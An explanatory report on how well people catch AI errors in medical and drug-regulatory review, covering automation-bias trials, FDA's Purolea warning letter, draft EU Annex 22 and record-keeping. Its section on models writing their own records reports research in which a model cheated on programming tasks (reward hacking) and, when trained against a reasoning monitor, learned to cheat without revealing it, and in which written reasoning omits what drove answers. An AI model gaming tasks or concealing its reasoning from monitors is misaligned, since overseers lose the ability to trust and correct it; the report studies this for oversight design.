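Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people and AI systems working together with each working alone. The combinations usually beat people working alone, but on average did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Someone who is worse than the model at a task will also be worse at judging when it has made a mistake.

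A trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) fits this pattern. They gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 without it, while the model alone scored 92. Physicians with access to the model mostly did not use its much better answers. A plan for human review should also account for the risk that reviewers override correct findings.

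Later trials planted errors in the AI's output. In 2025 researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points.

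NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, adds that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the physicians safe reviewers.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. This is a useful gain, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one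 that language models tend to share.

Extracting data from study reports is the task closest to a regulator's desk work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction by a version of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison took place during six real systematic reviews and covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The verified AI data were wrong in 9.0 per cent of items and the human data in 11.0 per cent, with major errors in 2.5 and 2.7 per cent respectively. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

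On these figures, AI with human checking was at least as good as the usual method. But 9 per cent of the AI's work was still wrong after a person had checked it, mostly because items were missing. Nobody planted errors or counted the model's mistakes before the check, so the study does not show what share of errors the reviewers caught. The models have since improved a lot, which should leave fewer errors to find but may also make reviewers less watchful.

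### Experience, time pressure and explanations

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but made no difference to those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. An agency that staffs its AI reviews with junior people could therefore see average quality rise while its reviewers still miss the worst errors.

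In the tumour-cell experiment, experts under time pressure did not adopt wrong answers more often, but they relied on the model more, and when it misled them their estimates ended up further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many review systems are built this way, with one click to approve and a form to fill in to object.

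Explanations of an AI system's outputs have not reliably helped reviewers catch its errors. A reviewer could in principle use an explanation to find mistakes, but a persuasive one can also increase trust in a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro's team likewise found no significant benefit from showing explanations or confidence levels.

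Some researchers think automation bias is exaggerated. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments that found it paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their own job. This is a fair criticism of the older literature, but it applies less well to the radiologists and pathologists above, who were doing recognisable versions of their work, although none was treating a patient.

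Experts may also judge the evidence correctly but still defer to the AI when deciding what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee radiologists saw AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Similarly, an agency reviewer might record a doubt about the liver prediction in their notes but ignore that doubt in their recommendation.

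### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from a trial in which nobody had to approve the AI's verdict. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

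Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, while 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups got the all-clear. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings.

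Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared within two years, before the next screening, so screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers (6.4 of 7.95). In the control group the counts were 5.0 and 1.76. Most of the gain in the percentage detected therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the fall in later cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Screening can find slow cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and these raise the percentage without helping anyone. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths. It did show that cutting the reading work had not raised the rate of later cancers by as much as 20 per cent, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

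The software determined how much human attention each examination received, but the radiologists still read the images themselves. In an approval system, the person instead starts from the machine's answer and has to find a reason to disagree. An obviously harmless case also gets the same brief look as a dangerous one.

A company can catch many more errors by running strong tests on some findings than by spending the same money on weak reviews of all of them. Suppose it has 1,000 AI findings, of which 50 are wrong. Under the earlier decision rule, a weak review costs 10 and catches 10 per cent of errors, while a cell test costs 25 and catches 90 per cent. Weak reviews of all 1,000 findings cost 10,000 and catch five errors. The same money buys 400 cell tests. If the company picks the 400 findings at random, they will include about 20 errors, and the tests will catch 18. If it can rank the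 findings by risk well enough to put 35 of the 50 errors among the 400, it will catch about 32.

Much then depends on the software's ranking, because a cancer it scores 9 gets one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study with Norwegian screening data, found that the version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, and a newer version to 93.5 per cent. Another update could lower that share, so a screening programme would need to test each new version before using it to allocate readers.

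### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that called for some form of human oversight of government algorithms. The policies depended on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, and Green found that the experimental evidence mostly contradicted this assumption. The requirement then gives false comfort, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will be watching. If something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought the tool or the firm that built it.

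A warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how this can happen, although it came from a private vendor and not a government. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been seeing the alerts all along, but as Sánchez notes, they saw them one patient at a time, and nobody can judge a model's error rate that way.

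Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the tool.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept much of this but reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. People can also explain a decision to those it affects, treat them with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles a person should fill and to equip the person for it. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that oversight can work if its designers assume that overseers will fail, for example by having several people decide together, limiting how long they serve and letting others contest their decisions.

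The experiments suggest that Green's description of the evidence was a little too bleak, at least for medicine. The French pathologists caught most of the cancers the model missed, though they could examine the slides themselves. Green's remedy still holds, because only testing could show which reviewers were useful. FDA's draft guidance moves in this direction by advising companies to measure how well the person and the model perform together. The EU's AI Act is weaker on this point. For high-risk systems, it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the Pakistani physicians presumably had it after their 20-hour course.

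### Making the reviewer more independent

The simplest change is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first makes reviewers less likely to defer to the AI, which helps when the reviewer is good and the errors are serious, but wastes good advice when the model is clearly better.

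Unaided review may also keep reviewers in practice. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of their unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods and the patients may have differed. If the effect is real, reviewers who never work unaided will slowly lose the skill their review depends on.

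Blinding goes further than judging first, because the reader never sees the AI's result. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without it. If the software's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than ordinary double reading. Blinding protects especially against errors of omission, since readers who don't know that the software cleared an image can't become less careful because of it. Triple reading requires extra meetings and a human reading of every case.

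Planted errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real bags. Suppose a company plants 30 errors in a batch of AI-drafted summaries and its reviewers find 24, or 80 per cent. If they also find 16 genuine errors, the estimated total is 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20, so about four remain. With only 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent, which would put the total between 17 and 26. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but a misplaced decimal is easier to plant than a subtly wrong reading of a liver biopsy. The company must also remove every planted error before it sends the file to an agency.

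Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the AI, because it is easy to do. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers correct half of those errors, the rate is 5 per cent. It is also 5 per cent if a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers correct every error, but the first arrangement leaves one case in twenty wrong and the second leaves none. Overrides can also be mistaken. The pathologists in France disagreed with the model in 32 per cent of cases, and they were correcting a mistake in only about 30 per cent of those. By contrast, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, found that the AI was wrong in 76 of the 86 instances in which most of the radiologists contradicted it. Sánchez proposes override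 rates as a safety indicator but says they need to be validated first. They would be much more informative to a regulator if reviewers were also tested with planted errors, and an unexplained drop would be worth investigating in any case.

Another way to save effort is to send people only the items on which two systems disagree. *EviSearch* (2026) is a tool that does this for clinical trial data, using several AI agents. The method is reliable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 10 per cent of items. If their errors are independent, people review about 18 per cent of the items, and at most 1 per cent are wrong but go unreviewed. If half of each agent's errors are identical to the other's, people review only 10 per cent, but 5 per cent are wrong and go unreviewed, so a smaller workload can mean more missed errors.

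A person and a model can serve as the two readers instead. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first and a radiologist second. When the first reading was wrong, radiologists were more willing to overturn it if it came from the AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower than with two human readers (80.8 versus 85.0 per cent) because, at the chosen setting, the AI raised too many false alarms for the second reader to correct.

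Developers can also withhold the outputs that a model is unsure of. In the treatment experiment, this raised clinicians' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 50 to 55 per cent, still below the 62 per cent they achieved without AI. But clinicians missed more cases that needed treatment, perhaps because they took a missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### From the clinic to the agency

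None of these reviewers was assessing a drug application, and there are reasons to expect a regulator to do better. A radiologist may spend a minute on an image, whereas FDA reviewers have months, work in teams from several disciplines and can send the company questions. Regulators also have different habits. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people in Switzerland who work with animal studies. The two in regulatory or ethics roles looked for compliance with Good Laboratory Practice, independent replication and detailed study reports. If reviewers asked for replication of AI-generated evidence too, they would have a check that does not depend on the model.

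They also mostly reviewed evidence that applicants had submitted, instead of searching for their own. This exposes them to errors of omission, because a study that an AI search tool missed will not be in the file.

Much regulatory evidence is harder to check than a mammogram, and people defer more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Toxicologists would therefore probably catch wrong liver predictions at a lower rate than the 60 per cent the French pathologists achieved.

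In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the FDA think that software can increasingly handle drug-safety tasks with a clear right answer, such as spotting duplicate reports of side effects, but that judging whether a drug caused a reaction still needs an expert. They warn that a language model's summary may leave out something that changes how a safety signal looks. In their pilot, a language model that extracted safety details from reports also invented some of the numbers marking where each detail began and ended in the text, which makes it harder for a reviewer to trace a detail back to its source.

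Experiments that test whether toxicologists or drug-safety reviewers catch planted errors are hard to find, but an agency could run one fairly cheaply. It could take old applications whose outcome is now known, replace some of the study summaries with AI versions that contain realistic mistakes, and give them to reviewers under normal deadlines. Half of the reviewers would also get the underlying data. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the catch rate comes from expertise and how much from having the data to check against.

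## Who answers for an AI finding, and what must be written down?

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions for making each product. It had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with the law. FDA investigators also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing in advance that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. The firm replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

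In *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), FDA cited this reply as an example of overreliance on AI. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for such work, any output "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit, the department that approves or rejects what the firm makes.

FDA based this on a regulation that does not mention AI. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The unit would have had the same duty if a consultant or new employee had written Purolea's documents. A specification sets the limits a batch must meet, so if a purity limit is wrong, the company can test every batch correctly and still release bad ones.

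DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time FDA cited a drug maker for improperly relying on AI in its manufacturing duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

The letter is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a competent company. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes, and two of them were unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. It had already stopped production before FDA sent the letter. The letter also concerns manufacturing records, and no similar FDA action over an AI safety finding has drawn comparable attention.

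*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thinks FDA objected to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI. Richardson adds that nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to see that the AI was wrong. A signature on each document would therefore have changed little. The firm needed someone who could have written the documents without the AI, or at least recognised what was missing.

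### Must a person review every output?

In May 2026 Michael Davis, then acting head of FDA's drug centre, repeated the demand in broader terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), citing the trade publication Inside Health Policy, quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output "before it can be acted upon". FDA would treat over-reliance as a violation of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making drugs of consistent quality. Davis has since become the centre's permanent director (pharmaphorum, *FDA makes acting CDER, CBER chiefs permanent*), so his remarks probably still reflect the agency's position.

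The National Law Review article, by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, raises the question of how much review this requires. If companies could review less as they showed a tool to be more reliable, they would have a reason to build and test better tools. If FDA leaves the question open, quality staff will keep reviewing everything, because they gain little from saving time and could be held responsible for a violation.

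The law has long required a firm's quality unit to check documents like Purolea's. The unit must approve every procedure and, under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, review all production records before the firm releases a batch. This makes sense for a master production record, since a firm approves it once and then follows it for every batch. Reading it carefully takes a few hours, while an error in it could spoil millions of tablets.

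A literal reading of "any output" works badly for other uses. In FDA's Drug B example, a person who had to clear each software output would be inspecting every vial, which is the job the software took over. The letter also gave procedures and specifications as examples of output. A warning letter addresses one firm and doesn't set a rule for others.

Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), co-written by a software vendor's chief executive, also argues that the amount of review should depend on risk, with a draft training outline needing less than a master production record. It cites the international guideline on quality risk management, ICH Q9(R1), under which companies match their effort to the risk but may not use a low risk rating to avoid a legal requirement. The most workable reading is that a person must approve every document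 that governs how a firm makes a drug, while review of routine outputs can decrease as evidence builds that the AI is reliable for that particular use.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of national inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to the EU's GMP guide that would allow such a trade. Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a company that relies on a person to make the final decision may test the model less. In return, it must define that person's responsibility in advance, monitor their training and performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. If the stakes are high or testing was limited, the person may have to review or test every output.

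Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, considers the human side of this trade harder, since companies are used to testing software but have seldom had to prove that their reviewers are consistent. Draft Annex 22 also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most companies have never measured how often their staff get that process wrong.

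Bhandari describes a case in which people reviewed every output and still missed a serious fault. A European drug company had built a tool to read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedure) and propose a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared several months of results by site, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. If a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium, even when the deviation was high risk.

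Nobody could have seen this in a single report, but a count across reports would have shown it. If one deviation in five is normally high risk, the chance that 30 in a row include none is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. A person was already clearing each output, so a rule requiring that would have changed nothing.

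The draft is stricter than FDA about which models companies may use. It bars them from using models that keep learning, or that can give different outputs for the same input, in any work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. That rules out large language models for such work, but companies may use them in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for the outputs. FDA would let a careful firm write specifications with an AI agent and then check them, but the European draft could be read as forbidding this, since specifications directly affect quality.

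This ban may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and many stakeholders opposed prohibiting particular technologies outright, according to GMP-Verlag's *European GMP regulations*. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA held a workshop on controls that might make generative AI acceptable. Drapeau infers from the workshop that EMA means to soften the ban. This is plausible, but EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* states only that the agency is still considering the consultation results.

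Annex 22 was still a draft in November 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The annex will cover only manufacturing. The group was still discussing whether to write AI guidance for evidence from laboratory and animal studies.

### What a documented decision pathway holds

A company that submits an AI toxicity finding therefore has to work out for itself what to record, using FDA's draft guidance and older rules. The table shows an example record for an invented compound, K-17, and an invented liver model.

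| Item | Entry for K-17 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Does K-17 need extra liver monitoring in its first trial in people? The score is one of several pieces of evidence | Whether anyone later used the score for a different purpose |
| Input data | The compound's structure file. A chemist confirmed on 2 March that it matches the batch for the trial | Whether the model scored the right molecule |
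| Model version | Version 3.2, from an outside vendor, trained on drugs approved up to 2019 | Whether the test results belong to this version |
| Settings | A cut-off of 0.50, fixed on 20 February | Whether anyone moved the cut-off after seeing the score |
| Test results | Of 240 drugs kept out of training, the model cleared 130, of which 20 were harmful | How often a clear verdict is wrong (15 per cent) |
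| Applicability domain | Similarity to the nearest training drug is 0.42. The plan's minimum is 0.50 | Whether the test results apply to K-17 |
| Output | 3 March: a score of 0.31, "no liver concern". The log shows one run | Whether the report matches what the model produced |
| Human review | The toxicologist wrote "uncertain" before seeing the score | Whether the reviewer had a view independent of the model |
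| Override | The toxicologist changed "no liver concern" to "inconclusive", because K-17 is outside the domain | Who disagreed with the model, and why |
| Independent verification | No damage to human liver cells at up to 40 times the expected peak concentration in blood | Whether other evidence supports the conclusion |
| Conclusion and signature | "Cell test negative; measure liver enzymes weekly." The head of toxicology approved this on 14 March | Who answers for the finding |

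The override matters most in this example because it shows that the company gave the score almost no weight and is relying on the cell test. Without it, a reader would find a reassuring score and a reassuring cell test in the file and take them for two pieces of evidence that agree.

The log of runs matters most when a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a language model, asked to assess a compound, concludes "no liver concern" 30 per cent of the time and raises a concern otherwise. A company that asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one "no liver concern" answer (1 − 0.7⁵). If it files only that answer, the report looks the same as an honest report of a single run.

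Pharmaceutical Technology suggests that firms need not keep every informal prompt, but should decide in advance which inputs and reviews they would need to defend the final decision. For drafted documents, it lists the approved sources, the reviewer's main checks, the changes made before approval, the quality unit's clearance and the version history. This is reasonable for a draft procedure, but for a safety finding the company should keep every run that could have changed the conclusion, because an outsider cannot otherwise tell whether the company chose among the runs.

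A rat study has a study director who must sign the final report. FDA's Good Laboratory Practice regulations define a laboratory study as an experiment in living organisms or in test tubes, so a score calculated from a chemical structure appears to fall outside them. The company therefore has to choose who signs for the score. When it later applies to sell the drug, a company official signs a form certifying that the data have been reviewed and are true to the best of their knowledge. That official will rarely know anything about the model and relies on the people named further down the record.

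### Electronic records and the EU AI Act

Since 1997, FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, have applied to records that other FDA rules require and that a company keeps electronically. The system must log who created, changed or deleted an entry and when, without hiding what was there before. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. The head of toxicology's entry for K-17 would meet the signature requirement.

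Whether an AI tool's workspace falls under Part 11 depends on how the company uses it. Pharmaceutical Technology advises companies to settle this before an inspection. If staff move a draft into a controlled document system and approve it there, the Part 11 assessment may cover only that system. If the toxicologist's reasons for overriding the model exist only in a vendor's chat window, that chat is part of the record, and the company needs to be able to produce it.

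Part 11 requires a log of what operators enter and do, and its drafters assumed those operators would be people. If an AI agent edited files under a toxicologist's login, the log would show its changes as the toxicologist's. Companies can avoid this by giving each agent its own account. The EU's equivalent, Annex 11 of its GMP guide, dates from 2011. The Commission consulted on a revision together with Annex 22, but that revision is also unfinished.

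The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties, but they will rarely apply to toxicity predictions. High-risk systems must automatically record events while they operate. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

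The list covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, but not evidence about the safety of medicines or chemicals. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Software that diagnoses patients may count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but the model that scored K-17 almost certainly does not.

Six months would be too short for drug evidence in any case. FDA's laboratory rules generally require companies to keep study records for two years after approval, or five years after they submit the results, and a liver problem may take more than six months to appear.

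One duty in the Act does apply to drug companies. Like any organisation that uses AI at work, they must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Since the July amendment, they do not have to bring staff up to a particular level, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains. A company could therefore comply by running a course that leaves its toxicologists unable to judge the AI models they use.

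### Can a model write its own record?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments show that this text can leave out what decided the answer. A company that files it as the explanation of a finding may therefore have an incomplete record. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models the same questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers knew that the hint had influenced it. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in only 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

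Similarly, if an employee in a toxicology department mentions in a prompt that the team expects K-17 to be clean, the remark could shift the AI's verdict while the AI's written reasoning covers only chemistry.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the problem without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These results do not show how newer models behave.

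Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, against 60 per cent for one that saw only its actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the model to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google DeepMind researchers argued the same year that written reasoning is harder to fake when the model can't solve a task without writing out the steps. This protection weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without written steps.

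Drapeau makes the same point about drug manufacturing, and thinks a plausible explanation can be worse than none. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the company may not have the full text to file.

A company should therefore file the reasoning as one more output for the reviewer to check. The log of an agent's actions is stronger evidence, because ordinary software can record which databases the agent searched, which files it opened and what numbers came back, regardless of what the agent later writes. The company can also test an explanation by changing the input. If the verdict on K-17 changes when someone deletes the remark about a clean result, the remark affected the verdict, even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

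### Blame without control

Naming a person who answers for a finding is meant to make that person careful, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it can instead give everyone else someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

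One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. When an indicator light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. They then cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A toxicologist who signs for a model's finding of "no liver concern" is in a similar position, because the display shows only what the model calculated.

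The usual reply is that liability makes firms check. US food and drug law can hold executives liable even for work they delegated. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. The Court held that the law can punish executives who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, but allowed them to argue in their defence that they were powerless to do so. This ties blame to control, as Elish would want. FDA likewise addressed its Purolea letter to the owner, who remained responsible whatever the firm's arrangements with contractors, rather than to a junior employee who had typed the prompts.

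Liability has weaknesses as a safeguard, though. The National Law Review's point about quality staff suggests that it changes behaviour, but staff may read and sign more without catching more errors. Liability also works poorly on a firm that can close. Purolea had stopped production, but drugs it had already sold were still on the market. Harm to the liver may come to light years after the person who signed has moved to another company. The firm responsible may then discipline someone more junior than the executives the law is aimed at.

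Elish's worry would matter less if signatories had real power over the finding, which requires the underlying data, enough time, the right to reject the result, and a budget for an experiment. K-17's toxicologist had all of these and used them to override the model and obtain a cell test. If a manager had refused to pay for the test, the record should have named the manager and given the reason, so that a later inquiry would not blame the toxicologist for the manager's decision.

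Drapeau would also require proof that signatories can review AI output competently. A company would qualify a particular person to review a particular version of a system for a particular task, and would reassess if any of the three changed. Suitable tests include whether the reviewer can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This is stricter than requiring attendance at a training course, and the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that the stricter standard is needed.

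### When the vendor withholds the details

Companies often rent their models, so the person who signs may answer for a system that nobody in the company can inspect. The draft Annex 22 requires a company to have and review the documentation on a model's training and testing, even if a supplier built the model. Drapeau doubts that users of large commercial models can comply. They cannot see the training data, so they cannot prove that it excluded their test cases. The vendor may also change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without telling them, and their test results would then no longer describe the system they are using.

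The EU's AI Act helps a little. Since August 2025 the makers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. But a toxicologist cannot determine from a summary whether 240 particular drugs were in the training data.

Drug makers already handle a similar problem with ingredients. Under US rules, a company may rely on a supplier's certificate of analysis if it tests the ingredient's identity itself and checks at suitable intervals that the supplier's results are reliable. FDA's letter faulted Purolea for accepting such certificates without establishing that the suppliers' analyses were reliable. A company could likewise accept a vendor's test report for a model if it regularly runs the model on compounds whose effects the company already knows. The best test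 cases are the company's own abandoned compounds whose results it never published, because those results are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

Regular runs would also reveal many silent changes, at least in a model that normally gives the same answer each time. If an update changes 2 per cent of the model's answers, a set of 100 compounds has an 87 per cent chance of showing at least one change (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If it changes only 0.5 per cent, the chance falls to 39 per cent, so the company should also ask in the contract for a fixed version, notice of any update and continued access to retired versions. Without access to retired versions, an inspector reading the record for K-17 could not run the model again.

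Vendors have some legal reasons to cooperate. The National Law Review warns that drug makers could sue a developer who exaggerated what a tool can do. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It is less clear whether the directive would cover a vendor whose model only helped a drug company decide how to run a trial.

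A vendor that will not show its files to customers may be willing to show them to a regulator. The National Law Review suggests a voluntary qualification programme for manufacturing tools, similar to the one that qualified AIM-NASH, which would also give vendors a commercial advantage. But a qualification tied to one locked version would be of little use to a vendor that updates its model every few weeks.

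## What can be done when there is too much AI output for people to check?

An AI agent can produce 10,000 toxicity findings overnight. If a toxicologist needs half an hour to check each one properly, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about three working years. If the company wants every finding signed within a month, the toxicologist has about a minute for each. This would satisfy a rule that a person must review everything, but the review would catch few errors.

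Mo expects the gap between AI output and people's capacity to check it to grow quickly. The length of the tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years while people's capacity to check stayed the same, the gap would grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000. This extrapolation is crude, because task length doesn't measure how many reports reviewers receive, and reviewers can use AI too. Mo proposes three tiers of checking. Software would check every result for consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and experts would fully review high-stakes claims.

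### What a random sample shows

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen findings and all of them are right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers check 300 findings and all are right, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which still allows up to about 100 wrong findings among 10,000.

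The sample needed to check an error rate hardly grows with the number of findings, so sampling can keep up with an AI agent's output, while full review cannot. However, the number of errors that may remain does grow with the output, and an error rate of 1 per cent in a million findings means 10,000 errors.

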